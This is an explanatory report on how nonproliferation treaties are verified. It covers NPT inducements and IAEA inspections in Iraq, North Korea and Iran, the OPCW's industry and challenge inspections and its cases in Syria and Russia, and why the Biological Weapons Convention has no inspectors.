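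Export controls do little about the reasons for wanting a bomb. In *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, a memo for the American government, Rostow (1964) argued that Washington had to directly influence each country's particular calculations. For many countries, the most important question was whether an ally would protect them. Verdier notes that Norway ruled out nuclear weapons once it had joined NATO, while neutral Sweden kept a weapons programme until 1972. This suggests that an ally's protection mattered, though Sweden also had a larger industrial base and its own uranium. Sweden's prime minister told the Americans in 1963 that his country's choice would depend on whether West Germany got the bomb, so a treaty that bound West Germany could help restrain Sweden too.

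The United States also used its alliances to apply pressure. When South Korea announced it would buy a reprocessing plant from France, American officials threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction there. They also promised to keep American troops in the country. South Korea gave up the purchase. Taiwan had a similar experience in 1975–76.

A presidential panel, the Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, concluded by early 1965 that a major American effort could halt or slow the spread of nuclear weapons. It also thought other states were unlikely to forgo these weapons indefinitely while the superpowers continued their arms race. The race continued for another two decades, but most states still did not acquire nuclear weapons.

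### Why one treaty was not enough

Verdier offers a model of why a nearly universal treaty came with so many separate deals. He starts with pairs of rival states. Each would like to be the only one with the bomb and fears being the only one without it. Let *z* be the intensity of the rivalry, *c* the cost of building nuclear weapons and *d* the harm that the nuclear powers inflict on a state that refuses to join. The smallest reward that will persuade a state to join and comply is then:

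*a* = *z* − *c* − *d*

States with dangerous neighbours need larger rewards. States that would find a bomb very expensive need smaller ones.

Suppose ten states would each give up nuclear weapons for a reward worth 1, and an eleventh wants 10. A single treaty that gave every state the same reward would have to offer each of them 10, for a total of 110. Eleven separate deals would total only 20 but require eleven negotiations. The best option is a treaty worth 1 to each state plus a side deal worth another 9 to the eleventh, which also totals 20 but takes only two negotiations. If a twelfth state wanted 1,000, the nuclear powers would do better to leave it out and punish it.

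This matches the broad pattern well. Mexico and Senegal joined quickly on the treaty's own terms, South Korea needed threats and an American military presence, and Israel, India and Pakistan stayed out. Verdier also reports a statistical relation between the burden of complying for a state, the inducements it received and whether it joined.

The model has a less obvious implication for inspections. If a cheat has a probability *q* of escaping detection, the punishment for those who are caught must be at least:

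*s* = (*z* − *c*) × *q* / (1 − *q*) + *d*

A state for which *z* − *c* is 10 and *d* is 2 needs a reward of 8 to join. The punishment for cheating must be 12 if inspectors catch half of all cheats, and 92 if they catch only one in ten. Weaker inspections therefore require harsher punishments, which the nuclear powers may be unable or unwilling to carry out.

Verdier does not explain why the nuclear powers cooperated at all. He treats them as a single player, although the two most important were preparing for war with each other. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that the superpowers learned from early proliferation how badly it could disrupt their own alliances, and colluded to prevent more of it. In their theory, the superpowers had to coerce some states to achieve wide restraint, but could do so only because most others complied voluntarily.

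One incident from 1977 fits this account. The Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari desert, and Western pressure helped to stop it. South Africa still built its six weapons, so collusion could make a bomb harder to get but did not always prevent a state from getting one. Lavoy recounts that some American officials had earlier wanted to attack China's nuclear sites jointly with the Soviet Union, but Moscow refused. That refusal is still consistent with Coe and Vaynman's theory, because it came before the NPT and the theory holds that the superpowers learned to collude from experience.

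Pakistan is a harder case for the argument that the superpowers colluded to prevent proliferation. Their rivalry got in the way during the 1980s, when the United States kept sending Pakistan aid despite strong signs of a weapons programme, because it wanted Pakistani help against Soviet troops in Afghanistan. American intelligence agencies had warned in 1966 that the two superpowers might not put nonproliferation ahead of their other goals.

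Coe and Vaynman find support for their theory in data on how the superpowers reacted to states that refused to join the NPT or broke it. They infer from the theory that the regime substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. This is some evidence that policy mattered, but the data don't show which states would otherwise have built a bomb.

### Iraq and North Korea

In Verdier's equilibrium, every state that joins the treaty also complies with it, but Iraq joined and cheated. Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and checked the material Iraq had declared. After the war, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far greater powers, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Iraq had done some of this work at Tuwaitha, in buildings the earlier inspectors had no routine right to enter.

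The inspectors had checked Iraq's declared material, but much of the weapons programme was elsewhere, so better accounting would not have solved this problem. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model *Additional Protocol*, an agreement that states can sign to give inspectors wider rights. A state that accepts it must report much more, including uranium mines and the manufacture of centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit additional locations, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. About 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but it remains voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can decline to sign.

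In North Korea the inspectors did catch a discrepancy. The country had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It said it had separated a tiny amount of plutonium once, but samples suggested it had done so several times. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the treaty.

North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal again in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. Inspectors had given more than a decade's warning, but the Security Council, where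 China could veto any punishment, imposed no sanctions until 2006.

### Iran's missing inventory

Iran applied the Additional Protocol under a 2015 nuclear deal but stopped in 2021, three years after the United States left that deal. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, citing years of inadequate cooperation over undeclared nuclear material. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety.

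The IAEA's November 2026 report, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published in Persian, traces what followed. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation in July 2025. It agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo that September, then declared the agreement void in November. Iran has given the IAEA no information on the condition of its declared nuclear material and facilities, except for the Bushehr power station. Further strikes hit nuclear facilities in the war that broke out on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (2026).

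Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports the IAEA's last estimate, that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60% on 13 June 2025. If all of it were at 60%, it would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. The agency can no longer say how much is left or where it is. Inspectors also don't know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the attacks. They were due to visit it the next morning. The agency describes itself as "increasingly concerned", according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

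This means that the IAEA cannot rule out that Iran has diverted material to a bomb, though none of it proves that Iran has. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran justified the lack of access by citing security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites as of 19 November, when the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

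### The 2026 review conference

The NPT's parties meet roughly every five years to review the treaty. Disputes over Iran dominated the latest meeting, held in New York in April and May 2026. Delegates from 130 states spent four weeks on a text that the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, never put forward for adoption. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a dispute over a line saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping the line, while Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities.

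NPT parties last agreed on a final document in 2010 (Jiji Press, *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document*, 2026). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that each of the three conferences since then deadlocked over a single regional dispute, and that review conferences should stop focusing on such disputes. This may slightly oversimplify the 2026 conference, since Viet said delegates had trouble agreeing on more than one section. By the end, negotiators had also removed their concerns about North Korea's nuclear programme and a direct call for talks to replace New START from the draft, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

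Viet called the third failure "disastrous for this regime". The failure left every state's legal obligations unchanged, because the treaty has no expiry date and safeguards do not depend on a final document. The greater danger is that states which gave up nuclear weapons will doubt that the other parties are keeping their own commitments.

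## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention inspect a worldwide industry?

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on fissile material, which is scarce and hard to make. Chemical weapons have no such bottleneck, because factories around the world make many of the ingredients by the thousand tonnes for pesticides, plastics and ink. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), therefore visit civilian plants to check that nobody is making new weapons. They also verified that a handful of states destroyed their declared stockpiles.

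### Destroying the stockpiles

The United States and the Soviet Union, which held the largest stocks of chemical weapons, began to discuss destroying them before the Convention existed. In September 1989 they agreed to exchange data on their weapons and visit each other's sites. On 1 June 1990 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a further accord, under which both countries would stop production, cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each by the end of 2002, and inspect each other's destruction work. The accord followed the pattern of the missile treaties, with two parties, an equal ceiling and reciprocal visits.

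The bilateral agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union never entered into force, partly because Moscow was short of money and had not settled how to destroy its weapons. It probably still helped the wider negotiations, since other states had less reason to fear that the superpowers would keep large arsenals while everyone else disarmed. The OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* requires the organisation to consider how to avoid duplicating bilateral agreements on verification. Because no bilateral scheme was operating, the OPCW verified the destruction itself.

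The treaty gave its original parties ten years, until April 2007, to destroy their chemical weapons. Even Albania, which had only 16 tonnes, missed the deadline by a few months after its incinerator broke down. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, sixteen years late. Chemical weapons are dangerous to destroy, and the treaty forbids possessors to harm people or the environment while destroying them. In Kentucky, residents fought a planned incinerator for years, and the Pentagon chose to neutralise the weapons chemically instead.

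During these delays, which could have looked like cheating, other governments could see that the stocks were still there and shrinking. The treaty requires inspections and monitoring instruments wherever a party stores or destroys declared weapons. The OPCW had carried out 3,518 of these inspections by August 2025, according to its background paper *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Besides the 72,304 tonnes of weapons, fourteen states had declared 97 former production plants. They destroyed 74 and converted 23 to peaceful use.

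The total excludes weapons that Japanese troops left in China during the Second World War, which Japan must also destroy. At a conference in November 2026, Chinese delegates said that Japan had missed four deadlines and might miss a fifth in 2027, according to *China urges Japan to accelerate destruction of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Much of the difficulty is that the weapons are buried and workers must first find them.

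### A broad ban and a shorter list

The treaty counts any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this rule the *general-purpose criterion*. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Police may therefore use tear gas to control a riot, but the treaty bans armies from using it as a method of warfare.

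Under this rule, a government cannot escape the ban by inventing a new poison. The rule also covers chlorine, which is on none of the treaty's lists. But inspectors cannot see what a chemical is for, so quantity is often the best available clue. A laboratory that tests gas masks may need a few grams of nerve agent but has no use for a tonne.

Inspectors need something more definite to work with, so the treaty also sorts certain chemicals into its three schedules. These lists determine what companies must report and where inspectors go, but they do not limit the ban. The National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention's *Guidelines for filling-up declaration forms*, written for Indian companies, give the inspection thresholds for Schedule 2, and the same National Authority sets out which plants making unlisted organic chemicals must report. The main annual thresholds are:

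| Category | Example | A plant must report above | Inspectors may visit above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, a nerve agent | 100 g for research or medicine; any amount for protective work | Any reported facility |
| Schedule 2, part A, starred | BZ, an incapacitating drug | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, rest of part A | Amiton, a discarded pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
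| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Methanol | 200 tonnes, or 30 if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The thresholds rise with the size of the civilian market. A threshold of one kilogram for phosgene would flood the OPCW with paperwork, and one of 30 tonnes for sarin would let a state build an arsenal. (Some proposals for AI agreements use training compute as a threshold in a similar way.)

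The last row includes methanol, which is not a weapon, because some plants that make unlisted chemicals have flexible equipment that could switch to making one, especially if they already handle phosphorus or fluorine, which are both in sarin. The OPCW planned 200 industry inspections for 2025, 130 of them at plants that make unlisted chemicals.

### One plant, from declaration to inspection

Suppose a company plans to make 5,000 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride in 2027 and sell most of it to weedkiller manufacturers. Phosphorus trichloride is on the Convention's Schedule 3 because it can also be used to make sarin.

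The company reports its plan to its government's national authority, the office that deals with the OPCW. In Britain it would follow guidance such as UKNA's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), which requires a form from every site that will make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in the coming year. Under the treaty's detailed rules, reproduced in FAS's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the government then sends the OPCW a declaration, due about 60 days before the year begins. The declaration must name the owner, the address, the building, the chemical and its purpose, but the company can give its planned output as a range, in this case 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes.

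By the end of March 2028, the government must send another declaration stating what the plant actually made, although some governments file late.

Because the plant makes more than 200 tonnes, it goes into a draw for inspection. OPCW software picks sites at random, but weights the draw to spread inspections around the world and to account for what each plant does. No Schedule 3 site can receive more than two routine inspections a year. Schedule 3 plants and plants that make unlisted chemicals also share a limit in each country of three inspections plus 5% of the country's declared sites, up to 20.

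This formula favours countries with large industries. A country with 100 sites can receive at most eight inspections a year, or 8% of its sites, while one with 1,000 sites can receive at most 20, or 2%. The cap makes the burden tolerable for big producers, but a cheat would be less likely to be inspected in a country with many plants.

If the draw picks the phosphorus trichloride plant, the government gets at least 120 hours' notice. The inspectors then have 24 hours on site, unless both sides agree to extend the visit. They can look at the areas where raw materials arrive, the pipes that feed the reactor, the outside of the reactor, and the storage and waste areas. They check whether the site matches its declaration and, above all, whether anyone there is making a Schedule 1 chemical. Turning phosphorus trichloride into sarin takes several further steps and a source of fluorine, so an unexplained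 supply of hydrogen fluoride would be a reason to ask questions.

Inspectors may take samples to check for undeclared scheduled chemicals, but they need the government's consent to send the samples to an outside laboratory, look at the company's records or inspect other parts of the site. A company that had been making nerve agent could use the five days' notice to move drums and shut down equipment. It would be harder to remove every trace from pipes and waste tanks, but inspectors would find those traces only if they were allowed to sample in the right place.

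By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, an average of about 170 a year. It planned 241 a year before the pandemic and 200 in both 2024 and 2025. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so at 200 inspections a year a typical site would be inspected about once every 25 years. The OPCW visits plants with more dangerous chemicals more often, which leaves very few visits for the rest.

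British guidance for inspected companies (DESNZ, 2016) describes the inspections as a way to build confidence and deter violations. Deterrence is hard to measure. No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have exposed a secret weapons programme. This could mean that companies are honest, or that violations happen at undeclared sites, since a government would have little reason to make nerve agent at a site it had declared.

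### Why companies accepted inspectors

Chemical companies had good reason to dislike foreign inspections, because an inspector who knows enough chemistry to spot a nerve agent may also be able to work out how a firm makes its products more cheaply than its rivals. But the industry also had a reputation to protect, particularly after reports that Western companies had supplied Iraq's chemical weapons programme in the 1980s. And if inspections were coming anyway, companies preferred to have a say in the rules.

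Industry associations from the United States, Europe and Japan advised the negotiators in Geneva during the 1980s. In September 1989 governments and company representatives met in Canberra, where the industry publicly backed a global ban. Governments ran trial inspections at working plants, with their own officials acting as the foreign inspectors. The trials let companies find out which questions would expose trade secrets while negotiators could still change the treaty text.

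Many of the limits on the phosphorus trichloride inspection reflect these concerns. The company declares a range instead of its exact output, and inspectors see the reactor only from the outside and need agreement to see the company's records. A separate annex requires OPCW staff to protect confidential information and sets out what happens if they leak it.

The treaty's trade restrictions gave companies another reason to support it. Parties may not trade Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that have not joined, so a company whose government stayed out could lose customers. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry's main association lobbied for it and warned that staying out could cost about $600 million a year in exports.

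Winning this support meant accepting weaker inspections. A team with free access to records and outside laboratories would learn more in 24 hours. But a stricter draft might have lost the support of the companies, and possibly of the legislatures that listened to them.

### Challenge inspection

A random draw can only pick sites that a government has declared. For undeclared sites, a party to the CWC can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory.

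The United States proposed inspections of this sort in 1984, when few people expected the Soviet Union to accept them. When it did so in 1987, American officials began to worry about their own secret sites, much as they had in the INF negotiations. Britain meanwhile held practice inspections at its military bases to see how much a host could hide without making the visit useless. These exercises helped produce a compromise called *managed access*, which lets the host protect unrelated secrets as long as it answers the inspectors' question.

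A government that wants an inspection sends its request to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council, a committee of 41 member states. *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the Council 12 hours to stop the request if it finds it frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping it takes three-quarters of all members, or 31 votes, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead. An accused government therefore needs the support of 31 Council members to block an inspection, whereas in the UN Security Council one permanent member's veto may be enough to protect it.

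The accused government must receive at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, gives the timetable after they land. If the government objects to the boundary the accuser has drawn around the site, it can propose a wider one. It must bring the inspectors to one of the two boundaries within 36 hours of their arrival. The two sides can then negotiate for another 72 hours, after which the government's boundary stands. The government must begin giving the inspectors access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival.

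With the 12 hours' notice, the total is 120 hours, the same warning that the phosphorus trichloride plant received. But here the inspectors spend much of the delay outside the fence, where they can photograph and log departing traffic, check vehicles under managed access, and take air and soil samples. They may not search people or private passenger cars leaving the site, so someone could still carry out a small item.

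Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with the host over what they may see. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It can limit sample analysis to checking for scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products, which would reveal a nerve agent but not the recipe for a new fuel. If a site has many secret buildings, the host can let inspectors choose a certain number at random to inspect. In return, it must make "every reasonable effort" to show that what it has hidden has nothing to do with the accusation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

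Nobody knows how well challenge inspections would work against a determined cheat, because no party had requested one by October 2025, as the OPCW confirmed, and no request is publicly known since. OPCW staff only practise them. For years the United States accused Iran of violating the treaty, but it never requested an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses the option for Syria, but no government took it up.

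No country has requested a challenge inspection in nearly thirty years, and there are several likely reasons. The accuser might have to reveal what its spies know, and the accused could demand an inspection in return. If inspectors found nothing, the accused would claim to be innocent, even if it had moved the evidence. The United States also set a poor example in 1998 with a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, a right the treaty does not contain. After so long without a request, the first one would be a much more hostile act than the negotiators intended.

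### What inspectors found

The most serious known violations came to light because someone used chemical weapons or a government fell. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened to bomb Syria, which then joined the treaty under a US-Russian plan. A joint mission of the OPCW and the United Nations supervised as Syria gave up more than 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. By January 2016 inspectors had verified that all of Syria's declared weapons were gone.

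But the OPCW never accepted that the declaration was complete, and the attacks continued. Researchers cited in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria* counted at least 336 chemical attacks during the war and attributed about 98% of them to the government. In April 2020 an OPCW team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces were behind several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the organisation's staff had formally accused a party of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Assad's government denied using them, and both the government and Russia claimed that opponents had staged attacks.

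Inspectors gained broad access in Syria only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. Between March 2025 and the spring of 2026 they visited 20 locations, took 19 samples and received more than 50,000 pages of documents, according to OPCW (2026). Assad's government had declared 26 sites, but a UN official told the Security Council that information given to the OPCW suggests more than 100 others may have been involved in the weapons programme, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. Early in 2026 the OPCW thought that at least two of the sites it had visited might need to be declared. By March, fighting in the region had put further visits on hold, according to a transcript in Rev's *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026). The undeclared bombs were found soon afterwards.

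The inspectors deserve some credit, because they had known since 2014 that the declaration was inconsistent. But they could not find the missing weapons while the government that had hidden them was still in power.

The Russian cases are different because the evidence came from victims. In March 2018 a nerve agent from the Novichok family poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England. Less than six months earlier, the OPCW had certified that Russia's declared stockpile was gone. Dawn Sturgess later died after coming into contact with a discarded bottle of the nerve agent. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison but did not say who had made it. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence. Russia denied any involvement and any Novichok programme, and suggested that Britain might have staged the attack. It proposed a joint investigation,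 but the Executive Council voted against it.

In 2020 the opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. German, French and Swedish laboratories found a Novichok-type agent, and OPCW tests confirmed that it was closely related to agents on the convention's schedules but not listed there. Russian officials said their own doctors had found no poison and complained that Germany would not share its data. Britain now says it is "highly likely" that Russia killed Navalny in prison in 2024 with epibatidine, a toxin found in certain frogs. Russian authorities attributed his death to natural causes.

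Russia and Ukraine have accused each other of using toxic chemicals in their war, and in May 2024 the OPCW considered both sides' accusations insufficiently substantiated. Late that year it reported that samples from the front in Ukraine contained CS, a common tear gas, but it did not identify who had used it. The UK Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, from November 2026, endorses a Ukrainian report that blames Russian troops, and notes that the OPCW's staff approved the report's methods. That is weaker than confirming its conclusion, and Britain wants the OPCW to identify the culprits independently. Russia denies the charge and says that Ukraine has used toxic chemicals against Russian soldiers.

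### What governments did about it

OPCW staff cannot open an investigation into alleged use on their own initiative. OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) reminded member states that only they can take "decisive action". The treaty lets them suspend a violator's rights, recommend joint measures such as sanctions, and refer grave cases to the UN.

The convention's members were slow to use these powers on Syria. In July 2020, more than three years after the March 2017 attacks, the Executive Council voted 29 to 3, with nine abstentions, to demand that Syria declare its remaining weapons within 90 days. Syria missed the deadline, as Al-Bab's *Syria's non-compliance over chemical weapons causes dilemma* (2020) recounts, and the question went to the full membership. In April 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights. They restored those rights in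 July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances", according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

Suspending Syria's voting rights at the OPCW was a mild punishment for gassing civilians. Harsher measures came from outside the treaty. The United States fired missiles at Syria in 2017 and again, with Britain and France, in 2018, while Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria, its ally. Neither the missiles nor the suspension persuaded Assad to declare what he had hidden.

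Governments responded to the Salisbury attack by expelling more than 150 Russian diplomats. They also added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, effective June 2020. The general-purpose criterion already banned these agents as weapons, so the change mainly affected what states must declare. In October 2021, 45 states asked Russia about Navalny's poisoning under the treaty's clarification procedure, which requires an answer within ten days. Russia replied with questions of its own. No government went on to request a challenge inspection.

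In November 2023 Russia lost its seat on the organisation's Executive Council for the first time, while Ukraine won one. FDD (2024), an American think tank that wants tougher action against Russia, credits Western unity and voting rules that let a large majority overcome obstruction. Those rules are an advantage over the Security Council, where Russia can block any resolution. But FDD also complains that members have still imposed no consequences on Russia for using chemical weapons.

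The inspectors also depend on governments for money. Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that missing American payments account for much of the OPCW's shortfall in 2026. The American share of the €83 million budget is €17 million, and the United States had paid only 20% of that by October, according to an expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026). That would leave €13.6 million unpaid, about two-thirds of the shortfall. The OPCW has used up an €8 million reserve.

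*Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) warns that the American funding halt puts the search for chemical weapons at risk. Britain has given £3.5 million to a separate fund for Syria since Assad fell, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. But the December pause in OPCW operations covers work partly funded by such donations, and the director-general said the affected activities include deployments to Syria.

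## Why does the Biological Weapons Convention have no inspectors?

The OPCW has a budget of about €83 million a year and teams of inspectors, while the BWC has about $2 million a year and no inspectors. The governments that negotiated the BWC in 1971 thought biological weapons had so little military value that a ban would not need inspections. In the 1990s its parties spent more than six years drafting an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001.

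### A weapon that seemed to have little use

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and confine its biological programme to defence. The country had been developing these weapons since the Second World War, but Nixon's advisers doubted that soldiers could use them effectively. A disease takes days to put troops out of action, so it cannot stop an attack already under way. Wind and sunlight make its effects hard to predict, and a contagious germ may spread back to the side that released it. The United States could also threaten a biological attacker with nuclear retaliation.

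The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson also argued to officials that, because biological weapons were cheap, perfecting them would show poorer countries how to threaten the United States. This argument works only if the weapons are effective, and American trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that germs sprayed from an aircraft could infect people across a very large area. The United States was giving up a weapon that might well have worked but added little to its nuclear arsenal. Nixon also hoped that other countries would follow. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), an article on the disarmament blog The Trench, quotes his hope of contributing to "an atmosphere of peace and understanding".

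Britain had already proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, which armies valued more. Its 1969 draft would have let the UN Secretary-General investigate alleged biological attacks. The Soviet Union wanted a single treaty on both kinds of weapon until March 1971, when it agreed to separate them. That August, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts, which left out the British investigation clause.

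Neither superpower pressed for inspectors. The Soviet Union had long opposed foreign inspections on its territory, and American officials doubted that inspectors could find a weapons programme small enough to fit in a few rooms. Both governments could accept a treaty without inspectors if countries would gain little by cheating. Holding out for inspectors would probably have meant no treaty, as happened with chemical weapons for another two decades. But a treaty without inspectors was safe only if other governments also thought biological weapons were of little use, and the Soviet government thought they were useful.

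### What a party can do about a suspicion

The ban in Article I depends on the purpose and quantity of an agent, like the general-purpose criterion for chemicals, but the treaty has no schedules or thresholds. It doesn't specify, for example, how many grams of anthrax a vaccine laboratory may keep. Article I also bans weapons, equipment and means of delivery designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes. It doesn't mention research, so a laboratory may study how a germ could become more dangerous if its government can justify the agents the laboratory keeps as protection against disease or attack.

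Article V requires parties to consult each other if one suspects another of a violation. Parties can also call a meeting of all members. Cuba called one in 1997, alleging that an American aircraft had spread a crop pest, and the meeting's officers could not reach a definite conclusion. Russia called another in 2022 over American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The United States and Ukraine denied that the laboratories had anything to do with weapons, and the meeting ended without agreement.

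Article VI allows a party to take a complaint to the UN Security Council. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Biological weapons biology and the ban* summarises the article as a right to request an investigation and a duty to comply with the Council's decisions. But the Council must first agree to investigate, so a permanent member can veto the request.

Russia made the first such complaint in October 2022, again about the laboratories in Ukraine, and asked the Council to set up a commission to investigate. Only Russia and China voted in favour, while the United States, Britain and France voted against and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto. The veto is a bigger problem for the programme Russia inherited from the Soviet Union, where the evidence of a violation is strongest, because Russia could block any investigation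 of it.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union helped write the BWC and, with Britain and the United States, kept its official texts. It was also secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. In the early 1970s it created Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories officially part of the civilian drug and vaccine industry. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, some of whom worked on plague, anthrax and smallpox.

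In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. American remarks in New Paradigms Forum's *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* give the toll as more than 100, which is possible but more than outside researchers have documented.

Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation under Article V in 1980 and got the same answer. Some American scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible, since anthrax occurs naturally in livestock. Meselson and his colleagues could not go to the city and map where the victims had been until after the Soviet Union collapsed. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the military plant, and animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away, a pattern that contaminated meat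 would not have produced.

For over a decade after a leak killed dozens of people, it remained in dispute whether the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. The most important evidence during that time came from people inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, reached the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop.

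### Three states try reciprocal visits

Pasechnik's account led Britain and the United States to confront the Soviet government privately. In January 1991, the Soviets let British and American specialists visit four Biopreparat sites. The specialists saw large fermenters and chambers for testing airborne germs, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. Soviet officials visited four American sites that December. Alibek, a member of the delegation, later wrote that he had found no sign of an American weapons programme.

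In September 1992 Britain, Russia and the United States agreed on a broader arrangement called the Trilateral Process. It was to begin with visits to non-military biological sites, which could take place at any time and in which visitors could take samples and interview staff. Visits to military sites would follow once the three governments had agreed on rules.

British and American teams visited several Russian sites in 1993 and 1994, and Russian teams visited sites in Britain and the United States. One was a Pfizer plant in Indiana, which the US Army had built during the Second World War to make biological weapons. Russian officials argued that the plant showed the United States had kept some capacity in reserve, although Pfizer had used it to make antibiotics.

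The three governments could not agree on rules for military sites, and the process gradually stopped in the mid-1990s. Foreign inspectors never got into Russia's main military biological laboratories. According to the same American remarks, Russia has refused to properly declare the end of the Soviet programme, and Vladimir Putin has gone back to denying that it ever existed.

The Trilateral Process failed even though it had only three parties, reciprocal visits and, at first, a Russian president who had admitted that there was something to inspect. Having only a few rivals who need to agree therefore does not guarantee that inspections will work. Missile inspectors could compare a count with a declared number, but in the biological visits the two sides disagreed about what the equipment was for. Russia also never provided a full account of its old programme to compare the sites against.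 Russian teams wanted access to private companies abroad, which had not caused the dispute and had their own secrets to protect.

### From a list of methods to a draft treaty

Meanwhile, the BWC's parties considered a verification system that would apply to all of them. In 1991 they appointed a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether verification was technically possible. The group assessed 21 methods, including satellite photographs, reviews of scientific publications, interviews, sampling and permanent monitoring at a plant. It reported in 1993 that no single method would be enough, but that some combinations could make governments more confident that others were complying.

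The parties then created the Ad Hoc Group, which began negotiating a legally binding protocol in 1995. Its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, produced a complete draft of more than 200 pages in March 2001.

Under Tóth's draft, governments would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories, and certain other sites, including vaccine plants. A new organisation would have picked some of the declared sites at random for short visits. The host government would have had about two weeks' notice and would have decided how much the visitors could see. If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, other parties could have asked for an explanation.

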